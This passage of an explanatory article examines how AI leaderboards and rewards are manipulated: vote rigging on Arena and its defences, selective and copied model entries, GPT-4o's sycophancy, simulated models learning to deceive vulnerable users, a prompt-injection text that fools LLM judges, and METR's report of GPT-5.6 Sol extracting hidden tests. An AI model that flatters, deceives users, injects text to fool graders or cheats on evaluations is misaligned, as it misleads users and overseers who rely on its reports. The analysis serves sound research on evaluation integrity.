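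Other AI leaderboards were somewhat less fragile. Changing first place took 28 of 29,845 votes on Arena's leaderboard for image understanding and 61 of 24,469 on the one for search. On MT-bench, a set of 80 carefully written questions with expert judges, it took 92 of 3,355, or 2.7 percent. The team suggests that the questions and judges made MT-bench's ranking harder to change, but MT-bench also had only six models, and its top models may have been further apart in score.

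Arena also publishes ranks that take confidence intervals into account, so models with overlapping intervals can share a place. This helps readers see which differences are too small to trust, but on some leaderboards, a model that had first place to itself still lost that status after the team removed a small share of votes. The team recommends asking voters how confident they are and using prompts that separate strong models more clearly.

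### What the defences can do

Before it began working with Huang, Nasr and colleagues, Arena already had bot protection from Cloudflare, limits on how fast people could vote and a system for detecting malicious users. In January 2025 it was adding a login and reCAPTCHA, Google's test for telling people from bots. These measures limit how many false votes enter the record.

The team judges such defences by how much they add to the cost of an attack, which it writes as

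cost = (N/m, rounded up) × cost per account + N × cost per action + cost of the classifier.

Here N is the number of actions (votes or battles) and m is the number of actions each account can take. Without any defences, one account is enough and each action costs almost nothing, so the attacker's only significant expense is the classifier, which the team put at no more than $440.

Bot checks make vote rigging more expensive but don't prevent it, because automated services solve them for a fee. Even a small fee adds up, since an attacker has to open tens of thousands of battles to cast a few hundred useful votes.

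Rate limits lower m, so the attacker needs more accounts. With a limit of 100 battles per account, the 45,000 battles needed to move Gemini into first place would take 450 accounts. A login makes each account more expensive for the attacker if it requires something like a phone number, which most honest visitors already have. A wealthy attacker can still buy accounts or hire people to vote. A strict limit would also exclude some of Arena's most active honest voters, and a login could change who takes part. The argument for both measures comes from the cost formula, not from an experiment measuring how much they reduce rigging.

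Researchers have done more testing on the detection of unusual voters. Huang, Nasr and colleagues' version calculates the probability L that an honest visitor would have produced a user's whole series of votes, and turns it into the score −2 ln L, which is higher for less likely series. The system flags a user if fewer than 1 percent of simulated honest users score at least as high. This catches attackers who vote at random whenever the target model is absent, but they easily avoid detection if they follow the public ranking in those battles instead, because they then look like ordinary voters.

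One response is to publish slightly altered scores, so that attackers who copy them can be detected. Adding more noise makes detection easier, but it also puts models in the wrong order on the public leaderboard. Min and colleagues found that an attacker can also evade the check by casting some votes normally. When about 20 percent of the attacker's votes were normal, the detection rate fell to 20 percent, while the target model lost less than 15 percent of its gain in rank.

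They also tested a simpler rule against attackers who always abstain, or always declare a tie, when the target is absent. Under this rule, the platform ignores the next 200 votes from anyone who gives the same response 100 times in a row. This removed 80 percent of the gain from an attacker who always abstained, but attackers can get around it by responding at random when the target is absent. Fleisig and colleagues recommend stopping people from viewing many battles without voting. That would hinder an attacker who votes only when the target appears, but not one who votes in every battle.

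Making models harder to recognise would weaken both kinds of attack. Arena's name filter does this only for models that identify themselves. Huang, Nasr and colleagues also suggest rejecting repeated prompts or giving votes on them less weight. An attacker who had to train a new classifier for every prompt would pay about $2.20 each time, or $99,000 for 45,000 battles. But Min and colleagues' classifier still worked on prompts outside its training data, so an attacker may not need a new one each time. Restricting repeated prompts also fails against a developer whose model leaves a hidden mark in its text.

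Attackers can spread their votes over many accounts, so Min and colleagues tried filtering individual votes rather than accounts. Their filter discarded any vote against a model whose predicted chance of winning was above a set threshold. Attackers who voted in every battle still raised the target model by nine or ten places when the threshold was 90 percent, and by six or seven when it was 70 percent.

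The lower threshold would discard many honest votes. If a model has a 75 percent chance of beating another, honest visitors will prefer the weaker model in a quarter of their battles, and the filter would remove all of those votes. Only the stronger model's wins and any ties would count, so its lead would grow even if neither model had changed. The filter would also remove upsets like the two that decided first place in Huang, Shen and colleagues' study, whether or not the voters were sincere. And if Arena kept updating the scores that the filter uses, an early lead could determine which later votes counted, so even a Bradley–Terry ranking could depend on the order in which votes arrived.

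## Selected entries, copied models and skewed prompts on leaderboards

Checks for dishonest voters don't help when every vote is sincere. A developer can still raise its rank by choosing which version of a model to enter or by entering several copies, and visitors can favour a model by choosing what to ask.

### The Llama 4 Maverick episode

Meta released its Llama 4 models in early April 2025, and Llama 4 Maverick took second place on Arena. Meta had entered a separate version, Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, which the public could not use. The Dutch technology site Tweakers reported that Meta acknowledged the difference, that the small print beside the result had mentioned it, and that the leaderboard had no explicit rule against entering a separate version.

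The platform called the entry "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and said that Meta should have made this clearer, in a statement that the blogger Willison (2025) reproduced. It also published more than 2,000 of the battles, added the public version of Maverick to the leaderboard and announced a policy change.

The votes measured how much visitors liked the experimental version, but readers took the result as a rating of the public one. Nobody has shown that any of the votes were false.

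### Private tests and unequal exposure

Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* revealed that Meta had also tested many other versions in private. Several of the study's researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete on Arena. They began looking into the platform after one of Cohere's models seemed to appear less often than proprietary rivals.

From January to March 2025, the team ran a script that collected 5,864 battles and asked each anonymous model who had trained it. On the main leaderboard, they found 27 private models from Meta, 10 from Google and 7 from Amazon, but none from a university. Meta had another 16 on the leaderboard for image understanding, for a total of 43. These counts are approximate because models can misreport their origin, and the team could not identify the makers of 14 other models.

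The team also found that some models appeared far more often than others. On their busiest days, individual models from Google and OpenAI took part in up to 34 percent of battles, while the highest share for Reka, a small company, was 3.3 percent. From January 2024 to April 2025, Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all data. Developers who serve a model through their own interface see every prompt visitors send to it, whereas those whose models run on another company's servers could request only 20 percent of their models' data.

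To test whether this data helps, the team trained three versions of a Cohere model, varying the share of Arena conversations in the training data. They compared each version with Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 Arena prompts with an automated judge. The win rate rose from 23.5 percent with no Arena data to 42.7 percent with a 30 percent share and 49.9 percent with a 70 percent share. Scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell slightly, so the training seems to have taught the model little beyond what Arena's visitors ask for. In January, visitors also repeated, word for word, 7.3 percent of the prompts Cohere had received in December 2024.

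205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles, though Arena officially listed only 47 as retired. Withdrawing models can distort the ranking if visitors' questions change. In a simulation with four models, the mix of tasks shifted halfway through, and withdrawing one model at that point changed the final order.

### Why the best of several scores is too high

Private testing can inflate a score even if all the variants are equally good. Each variant's score contains some random error, and a developer who picks the highest score tends to pick one that was raised by error. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the higher of two scores exceeds the true value by 0.56 standard errors on average.

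A Bradley–Terry score has a standard error of about 11 points with 1,000 votes and about 6.3 points with 3,000. The table shows the expected excess for equally good variants, assuming their opponents' scores are already well known.

| Variants tested | Excess in standard errors | Points, 1,000 votes each | Points, 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 9 | 5 |
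| 10 | 1.54 | 17 | 10 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 | 13 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 | 14 |

The excess grows slowly with the number of variants, so most of the benefit comes from the first ten or so. It also shrinks after release if the platform adds new votes to the test votes. With 27 variants and 1,000 test votes each, the winner's expected excess falls from 22 points to about 7 after 2,000 new votes. If the platform discards the test votes and rates the model only on new ones, the excess disappears at once.

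In practice, variants usually differ, so testing also finds the one that visitors prefer. If the variants' true scores vary as much as the random errors do, about half of the winner's apparent advantage is real and will last. That half reflects an ability to win Arena votes, which may or may not make the model more useful elsewhere.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* tested this on the live site by entering the same version of Cohere's Aya Vision 8B twice. The two entries scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya Vision 32B scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. Judging by the published confidence intervals, two identical models would differ by at least 17 points about a quarter of the time, so the gap between the identical 8B entries is what chance would produce.

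### Arena's reply

Arena first responded on social media that it publishes only the score of the model a company releases. Willison objected that a company can use the scores to choose which model to release. According to The Decoder, Arena also disputed that submitting several variants automatically gives a company an advantage. The calculation above shows that it does on average if the test votes count towards the published score, though the advantage may be small.

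LMArena challenged several of the study's claims in a longer reply, *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. One claim came from a simulation in which testing many variants raised the best score by 100 points or more. LMArena answered that this result depended on how much the researchers assumed the variants differed, and had nothing to do with actual Arena data. The study also gives inconsistent figures for the gain, with about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 for 20 in another. Random error alone can't produce gains of that size with 1,000 votes or more. LMArena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, close to the 14 in the table. The platform is therefore right that chance has a modest effect, but even 11 points can move a model up several places where scores are close.

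The reply also pointed out that the two identical Aya entries had overlapping confidence intervals, so their scores gave no evidence of different performance. The paper now includes the intervals, but a reader who looks only at the ranking would still see four models between two copies of the same one.

LMArena and the study disagree about the share of open models because they classify them differently. LMArena said open models made up 40.9 percent of the platform's data, compared with the 8.8 percent it attributed to the study. The lower figure covers only fully open-source models. Adding the study's 29.7 percent for open-weight models such as Llama brings its total to 38.5 percent, close to LMArena's figure.

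The data don't show whether all developers had an equal chance to test unreleased models. Arena said any company could submit as many variants as the platform had room for, and that it had evaluated nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. This fits the study's counts of three private models for OpenAI and one for xAI. Arena also said its rules for testing unreleased models had been public since 1 March 2024. But it promised to state explicitly in a future policy that everyone may test several variants, which suggests that the existing policy hadn't made this clear to smaller developers.

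Arena was also right that the Cohere training experiment did not measure performance on the live leaderboard. The study cites a 98.6 percent correlation between ArenaHard and Arena rankings, but a strong correlation across models doesn't mean that training a model to do better on ArenaHard would improve its Arena ranking by as much. Arena confirmed that it shows the best models more often, to give visitors better answers. Both sides therefore agree that some models are shown more than others, but disagree about whether Arena's reason justifies it.

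It promised, among other changes, to label a score "provisional" until 2,000 fresh votes had come in after release. Under the plan as first announced, the label applied only if a company had tested more than ten variants in parallel. A company that tested exactly ten would have avoided the label, even though the expected excess in its score was up to 17 points with 1,000 votes per variant.

### How a third model changes the order of two others

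Adding a model can change the ranking even if every existing vote stays the same. This follows from the link between Bradley–Terry scores and the Borda count, which Hays, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, prove for the case where every pair of models receives the same number of votes, s. At the best-fitting scores, each model's predicted wins equal its actual wins:

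wins of j = s × the sum, over all opponents l, of 1 / (1 + exp(R_l − R_j)),

where R_j is the score of model j. If A has a higher score than B, the formula gives A a better chance than B against every third model and more than an even chance against B itself. A's predicted total is therefore higher, and so is its actual total. Ranking models by score is then the same as ranking them by total wins, as the Borda count does. If some pairs meet more often than others, as on Arena, the two rankings can differ.

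Suppose model B beats model A in 55 of 100 votes. Another developer then enters model C, which loses to A by 80 votes to 20 and to B by 60 to 40. The table below shows what happens when the developer enters C once and then adds an identical copy. Every pair of models gets 100 votes, and the two copies split theirs 50 to 50 when matched against each other.

| Entries | A's wins | B's wins | Wins of each C | A's lead over B, in points |
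|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 45 | 55 | – | −35 |
| A, B and C | 125 | 115 | 60 | 25 |
| A, B and two copies of C | 205 | 175 | 110 | 57 |

Visitors still prefer B to A, but A now ranks first because it beats C more heavily. As more copies of C join, the votes between A and B matter less, and A's lead approaches but never exceeds 170 points, the gap implied by their results against C alone. A would gain even more if C won most of its battles with B.

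This works only because the votes do not fit a single scale of strength. Given the other two results, the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that A would beat C in about 55 of 100 votes. If that had happened, B would have kept its 35-point lead. A developer therefore needs a model C against which its own model does unusually well.

Fleisig and colleagues call this strategic nomination and tested it on the same 55 models as their voting attack. For each target, they found the model whose copies would help it most and added up to ten copies, each with the same battles and results as the original. The largest gain was 15 places, from 19th to 4th, but most were between one and seven. As with false votes, targets just below a cluster of models tended to gain more, and so did those whose win rates varied a lot between opponents.

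These gains are probably somewhat too high. Each copy reuses the original's results, including those due to luck, and the team chose the original whose copies helped most. On a live site, the copies would receive new votes, so some of that luck would disappear. An attacker would also have to persuade the platform to list ten near-identical models.

Models that developers enter for ordinary reasons can have the same effect on a smaller scale. When the team removed whole families of models from the data, the remaining models moved by as many as four places relative to each other. Removing an equal number of random battles reproduced some of these shifts, but not all.

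### Choosing prompts that suit a model

A visitor can promote a model by asking questions it answers especially well and then voting honestly, without having to guess which model wrote which answer. This strategic prompting works because the Bradley–Terry fit counts every vote equally, whatever the prompt.

Fleisig and colleagues split the Arena votes by language and found the language in which each target model ranked highest. They added as many as 10,000 copies of existing battles in that language, about a tenth of the total. Adding Hungarian battles raised Reka Core from 33rd to 18th, and adding Croatian ones raised Llama 3.1 8B from 38th to 23rd. As few as 500 added battles could change a model's rank. Selecting battles by prompt features such as creativity or mathematics produced gains of up to 14 places, so blocking sudden surges in one language would not be enough.

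Selection probably exaggerates these results too. The team chose the best of about 40 languages for each model and accepted any with at least 20 battles. With so few votes, a model that wins half of its battles in the long run could easily win 60 or 65 percent by chance, and copying the battles thousands of times makes that chance result look like solid evidence. In the team's own regression, models whose best language had fewer battles tended to gain more, which is consistent with this explanation. New honest votes in Hungarian might help Reka Core much less than the copied ones did.

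When the team added copied models and then skewed prompts, one target model rose 45 places, but only nine of the 55 models rose more than ten.

### Copies of one's own model

A developer can also enter several copies of its own model and leave them all on the public list. Hays and colleagues compare each copy to an extra lottery ticket, because each receives its own random set of votes and the developer benefits from whichever does best. If ten developers each enter one equally good model, each has a 10 percent chance of first place. If one of them enters five copies instead, its chance rises to 36 percent (5 in 14), and with eleven copies it rises to 55 percent.

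Every new entry also changes which opponents the other models face, which can help or hurt the developer. The team proves that this second effect becomes small as the number of models and votes grows. With enough of both, submitting an extra copy is worthwhile for any developer whose model has a reasonable but uncertain chance of winning a ranking the developer cares about.

They estimated the benefit by treating Arena's published scores from 1 January 2026 as the models' true strengths, simulating new votes with the Bradley–Terry formula and adding between one and five copies of each model. On the coding, expert and multi-turn leaderboards, which had fewer than 30 votes per pair of models, a single copy raised some models by about eight places on average. Gains on the main text leaderboard were much smaller because it had more votes, and models at the very top or bottom gained almost nothing.

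The simulated visitors all followed the Bradley–Terry formula, so these gains came almost entirely from chance and would disappear with enough votes. More votes don't protect as well against strategic nomination, which exploits real differences between match-ups. Nomination became slightly more effective when Fleisig and colleagues enlarged their dataset, which also increased the number of battles per copied model.

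### Limits, weights and other remedies

*The Leaderboard Illusion* recommends a strict public limit on private variants, for example three at a time for each developer, and permanent publication of every score. If each variant received 1,000 votes, cutting the number of variants from 27 to 3 would lower the expected excess from 22 points to 9. But a developer could test three variants and then another three, so the limit would have to cover a whole product launch. Scoring the released model only on new votes removes the excess, however many variants the developer has tested, but a reliable score takes longer. Neither measure would have prevented the Maverick episode, because neither checks that the version on the leaderboard is the one Meta released.

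Limits on public entries would also make copying harder. But a platform often can't inspect a proprietary model's weights, and a developer can alter a copy slightly to make it look new. A limit per developer wouldn't require the platform to recognise copies, but it might exclude companies that have many different models.

Fleisig and colleagues propose giving less weight to wins by low-ranked models. They first rank the models by head-to-head results, then give wins by the model at rank r the weight

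(1 − β) + β/r.

At β = 0 this is the ordinary Bradley–Terry fit, and at β = 1 the weights are purely harmonic (1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on). The Pacific state of Nauru uses a voting rule of this kind, and earlier research that the team cites found strategic nomination far less effective there than in Kiribati, which uses the ordinary Borda count for some elections. The next table gives the gains from nomination on the Arena data. Its last column measures agreement with the ordinary ranking, where 1 means the same order.

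| β | Largest gain in places | Mean gain in places | Agreement with ordinary ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 2.74 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 14 | 2.74 | 0.993 |
| 0.50 | 10 | 2.63 | 0.974 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2.81 | 0.946 |
| 1 | 12 | 4.39 | 0.852 |

Compared with the ordinary fit, β = 0.75 nearly halves the largest gain but slightly increases the mean gain, while β = 0.50 lowers both. The team prefers β = 0.75. The weights limit extreme cases, but nomination still works, and the team did not test them against other kinds of manipulation. They also favour models that already rank highly. At β = 0.75, wins by the first-placed model have a weight of 1 and wins by the second-placed model have a weight of 0.625. If the two had met only each other and split their votes evenly, the weights alone would put them 82 points apart.

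The team suggests countering skewed prompts by sorting prompts into groups and giving each group equal weight. With 40 languages, Hungarian would count for at most a fortieth of the score, no matter how many Hungarian prompts an attacker sent. But a language with only 20 honest votes would count as much as English, and an attacker could outvote those 20 with a few dozen votes. The result also depends on how the platform defines the groups. The team describes a more flexible version, in which similar prompts and answers share their influence, but only as a theoretical proposal.

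The platform adjusts scores for style by estimating how much features such as answer length affect votes and removing that effect. This could reduce the advantage of a model tuned to please visitors, such as the experimental Maverick, but only for the features the platform measures. It would do little about copied models or lucky test scores. Hays and colleagues leave the adjustment's effect on developers' strategies to future work.

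Under their own remedy, You-Rank-We-Rank, each developer ranks its own models. The platform fits Bradley–Terry scores as usual, then caps each model's score at the lowest score among the models its developer ranked above it. Suppose a developer enters two copies of a model and they score 1,052 and 1,069, like the Aya entries. If the developer ranked the lower-scoring copy first, both receive 1,052; otherwise the scores stay as they are. Either way, the developer's best score is the one its first choice earned, so the second copy provides no extra chance at a high score.

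In the simulations, this rule reduced the average benefit of copying to about zero, though some models still gained up to two places because a copy changed the competition. It also made the overall ranking more accurate, even when developers made moderate errors in ranking their own models.

Developers may have a reason to rank their own models falsely. Suppose a company's best model is proprietary and its second-best is open-weight, with a real chance of leading the list of open models. If the company ranks them honestly, an unlucky score for the proprietary model can lower the open model's position. Applying the rule separately within each list removes this incentive, but two models could then appear in a different order on different lists. Another version ignores the developer's ranking when the models' confidence intervals don't overlap, so a false ranking can't override clear evidence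 from voters.

The rule is also designed for models that all enter at once. On a live leaderboard, a developer could enter copies one after another and rank each new copy first until one scored well. The platform could require developers to rank new entries below their older ones, but then a developer's real improvements could never score higher than its earlier models.

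## Rewards gamed by the model in training: GPT-4o and automated graders

Outsiders and developers manipulate leaderboard rankings on purpose, but training can inflate a reward without anyone intending it, for example when users reward flattery or an automated grader accepts empty answers.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on Thursday, 24 April 2025, and finished the next day. The new version flattered users and, according to OpenAI's 2 May account, also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The problem was clear by Sunday, and that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Some 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

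In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In its May account, it said the update had combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, and that each had looked beneficial on its own. One of the changes was an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had kept sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement) in check. Adding a reward can do this even if nobody alters the old one, because training responds to the total. Suppose the primary reward gives a candid reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs reward gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If the thumbs reward has a weight of w and the primary reward has a weight of 1 − w, the candid reply leads by

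0.2(1 − w) − 0.4w = 0.2 − 0.6w.

It loses its lead once w exceeds one third. Neither of OpenAI's accounts gives the actual weights.

Before launch, the model did well on OpenAI's evaluation datasets, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and OpenAI had no launch test that measured it. OpenAI released the model because of the positive response from users, a decision it later called wrong. The user trial was poorly suited to catching sycophancy, since it relied partly on the same thumbs-up ratings that the new reward encouraged the model to collect. At Meta, Han and colleagues noticed a similar problem because they measured helpfulness separately and saw it fall as hearts rose.

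OpenAI is less sure what caused the sycophancy than what it changed and what its tests showed. In its May account, it calls its explanation an early assessment and says only that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. It also reports that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it has no evidence of a broad increase. Neither account describes a version trained without the thumbs reward, which would have shown how much that reward contributed to the flattery.

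OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even when live tests look good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and, in some cases, run an early trial with volunteers. In April it had said it would change how it collects feedback so that long-term satisfaction counts heavily. Most of these measures help the company notice a bad model before release. Arena can delete suspect votes and refit its scores, but a developer has no simple way to remove the effect of one reward from a model it has already trained, so OpenAI went back to an older version.

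### Users the model learned to recognise

Months before the GPT-4o episode, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, showed in simulations that training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can lead a model to manipulate and deceive users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model with safety training, and used other language models to play the users and rate its replies. After each round of conversations, they trained the model on the ratings and began again. They used a form of preference tuning that learns from ratings of single answers and doesn't need pairs to compare.

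Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In simulated therapy conversations, users gave good ratings when the model supported their drug use, theft or violence, so it learned to encourage these acts. In another setting, the model tried to book a ticket and the booking tool returned an error. Users couldn't see the error and disliked hearing about it, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded.

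At first, all the simulated users rewarded bad behaviour. The team then repeated the therapy experiment with a majority who rewarded good advice and a minority who could be won over by encouragement. The model saw a short background for each user, which suggested that those in the minority were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. Even when the minority made up 2 percent of users, the model learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while treating everyone else properly. The result held when the backgrounds didn't mention gullibility, so the model also seems able to use other recognisable differences to pick out these users.

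Such a small group isn't outvoted because the model can learn to tell its members from other users. Suppose the 2 percent reward only encouragement and the other 98 percent reward only good advice. Giving everyone good advice pleases 98 percent of users, giving everyone encouragement pleases 2 percent, and giving each group what it rewards pleases them all. Averages and medians limit a small group's influence on one shared score, but a language model can give each group a different answer, and within the small group nobody's ratings counteract the harmful ones.

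Targeting raises overall satisfaction by only two percentage points in this example, so average results barely show it. When 2 percent of users were susceptible, the trained model scored the same as the original on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Adding safety examples did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up 75 percent of the training data, but it improved the model's test scores. The team also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful-looking conversations before each round of training. In the booking setting, the model then stopped lying about the ticket but learned to talk users out of booking instead, which is harder to detect.

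No real users took part, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that one of their four settings was unrealistic. They argue that the results matter as long as a small minority of real users rate answers in this way, whether by mistake or to poison the training data. The experiments show that a model can learn to identify such a minority during training, but they don't measure how large it is in practice. Paid annotators are harder to target because the model usually has no information about the person who will rate its answer.

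### Graders that accept empty answers

Developers can avoid some of these problems by having a language model grade the answers, but automated judges have flaws that no human would share. Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* with a "null model", a program that returns the same text for every question. They entered it in three benchmarks judged by a version of GPT-4.

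Persuasive texts claiming that the answer was accurate and complete won less than 1 percent of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 instructions. The successful text instead imitated the format in which the judge receives the answers. It contained a command to ignore the answers above, followed by a fake instruction to output nothing and two fake, empty answers. Because these were identical, the judge tended to pick the first, which the team had labeled as its own model's. The team also designed the text to work when the order was reversed, and improved it by adding a string of characters found by random search on other instructions.

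| Benchmark | Best verified model before October 2024 | Null model, handwritten text | Null model, with optimised string |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, win rate adjusted for length | 57.5% | 76.8% | 86.5% |
| Arena-Hard-Auto, win rate | 82.6% | 67.2% | 83.0% |
| MT-Bench, score from 1 to 10 | 8.96 | 7.75 | 9.55 |

A benchmark could catch this trick by checking whether a model gives the same answer to every question, but Zheng and colleagues warn that someone determined to cheat could write subtler answers. A person has to design either attack, whereas a model in training can discover a flaw by trial and error.

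Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found such a case when one of their training runs collapsed. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, was given the correct answer and only had to check whether the model's answer matched it. But the model's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (words or pieces of words), such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", and the judge kept marking them correct. The team then tested a range of judges with ten empty answers of this kind. The next table shows how often the judges accepted them on a set of factual and common-sense questions.

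| Judge | ":" | "Thought process:" | Average of ten empty answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 77.2% | 73.0% | 66.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 49.2% | 67.0% | 51.4% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 28.9% | 10.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.7% | 11.7% | 9.0% |
| GPT-o1 | 0.4% | 3.4% | 0.9% |
| Claude 4 | 1.0% | 0.5% | 0.7% |

Larger judges were often easier to fool than smaller ones from the same family. Asking the judge to reason first, or taking a majority of several verdicts, didn't reliably help. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as the answer's true quality plus a bias plus random noise, which offers one explanation for why repetition fails. Taking several verdicts reduces the noise but leaves the bias, and training favours answers that increase the bias.

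Retraining the judge worked better. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 worked solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, labelled these fragments as wrong and added them to 160,000 ordinary grading examples. The smaller of the two retrained judges accepted none of the ten empty answers on the questions in the table, and it still agreed closely with human graders. The larger one still accepted a lone comma 5.1 percent of the time on another set of questions.

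Longer answers can also fool judges. Some developers grade open-ended work against a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. *OPD Before RL* (2026) reports that answers could earn high rubric scores by claiming to be correct, and that scores fell when the judge regraded them with instructions not to reward such claims. At one stage of training, all eight answers to a prompt received full credit in 41.2 percent of cases, so the rubric gave no signal about which of those answers to reinforce.

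### Which flaw a model finds first

A judge may have many flaws that a model never exploits, because the model never produces the empty answers that would trigger them. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) therefore define a pattern's exposure as how often the model produces it before training multiplied by how often the judge wrongly accepts it. Their model wrote 256 answers in each training step. A pattern that made up 2 percent of answers and fooled the judge 60 percent of the time would earn about 3.1 false rewards per step. One that fooled the judge 90 percent of the time but made up only 0.5 percent of answers would earn about 1.2.

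They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on mathematics problems against seven judges. The training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several answers to the same prompt and subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward to get that answer's advantage. Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

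In 12 of the 36 main runs, the model learned to exploit a flaw, and in all 12 it started with the pattern with the highest exposure. The pattern that most often fooled the judge came first in only six of those runs. The first pattern had collected between 234 and 804 false rewards before each takeover.

This shows that reward gaming depends on the model's starting point as well as the judge. The order of events matters too. In four later runs, a frequent pattern took over first, and in three of them a second pattern that fooled the judge more often replaced it before the run ended.

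The team had to plant the empty answers in the model beforehand by fine-tuning it on examples that included them. Only 19 of 174,760 answers from the original model matched any of the 14 patterns, and without planting, they did not take over within 300 steps. Newer judges also seem less vulnerable. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, released in 2026, accepted essentially only one of the 14. The results are therefore better evidence of which flaw a model will exploit than of how often this happens in ordinary training.

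### A measurement that depends on how cheating counts

Models can also exploit the tests researchers give them after training. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks. The set has more than 100 tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR uses the results to estimate a model's 50 percent time horizon, the length of task it completes half of the time.

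GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same set-up. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it had to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
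|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although all three use the same attempts. Leaving out the suspicious attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, which is why the interval is so wide. Counting the suspicious attempts as failures could understate the model's ability, because a model that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly.

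METR does not regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. It thought the model was not far ahead of its competitors, based on other benchmark results and the long-term trend. It notes that the wording of the tasks and instructions can affect how often a model cheats. It did not establish whether training had taught GPT-5.6 Sol to cheat. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post, but METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result.

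### A reward model in place of voters

Arena introduced AutoEval on 30 July 2026 to score new models before enough people have voted. Arena's policy normally requires at least 1,000 votes before a model gets a score, whereas AutoEval produces one in less than an hour.

Arena trained a reward model on millions of its visitors' votes. To score a new model, it samples prompts and answers from the live site and has the new model answer the same prompts. The reward model scores both answers, and the difference is converted into a probability that a visitor would prefer the new model's answer. Arena treats this probability as a vote, combines it with the human votes for other models and calculates the ranking as usual. It labels the result "AutoEval" and updates it once enough human votes have arrived.

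To test AutoEval, Arena trained a reward model on data up to the end of April 2026 and used it to score models released later. The resulting ranking correlated with the human ranking at more than 0.98. When two models were more than 10 points apart, AutoEval picked the better one over 90 percent of the time, and beyond 15 points it was always right. According to Arena, the reward model also predicts people's preferences 8 to 10 percent more accurately than general-purpose language models used as judges.

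With AutoEval, nobody can flood a new model with false votes in its first hours if a reward model supplies all the early votes. But the reward model was trained on votes cast before the new model's release, so those votes can now affect the new model's first score. Any bias in the reward model also repeats in every automated vote. If it estimates a new model's chance of winning at 52 percent when the true figure is 50 percent, the score will be about 14 points too high, and collecting more automated votes won't correct it.

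Developers could also train their own reward model on Arena's published votes and tune their models to score well on it before release. Some of that advantage would probably carry over to AutoEval. Arena's account reports no test with answers designed to fool AutoEval's reward model. AutoEval's strong correlation comes from models released before it had a public score, so it may weaken if developers start optimizing for that score. Human votes will eventually replace the automated ones, but perhaps not until after launch day.

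### Limits on how far training can push

Developers most often limit the effect of a flawed reward by penalizing the model for moving away from its starting version. This is called a KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. Under the formula behind direct preference optimization, an answer's optimal probability after training, p(y), is proportional to p0(y) × exp(r(y)/β), where p0(y) is its starting probability, r(y) is its reward and β is the strength of the penalty. If one answer's reward is exactly 1 higher than every other answer's, its odds therefore grow by a factor of exp(1/β). The table shows the effect on a rare answer and on a common one.

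| β | Odds multiply by | Answer that starts at 0.001% | Answer that starts at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 0.007% | 45% |
| 0.2 | 148 | 0.15% | 94% |
| 0.1 | 22,000 | 18% | over 99.9% |
| 0.05 | 485 million | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

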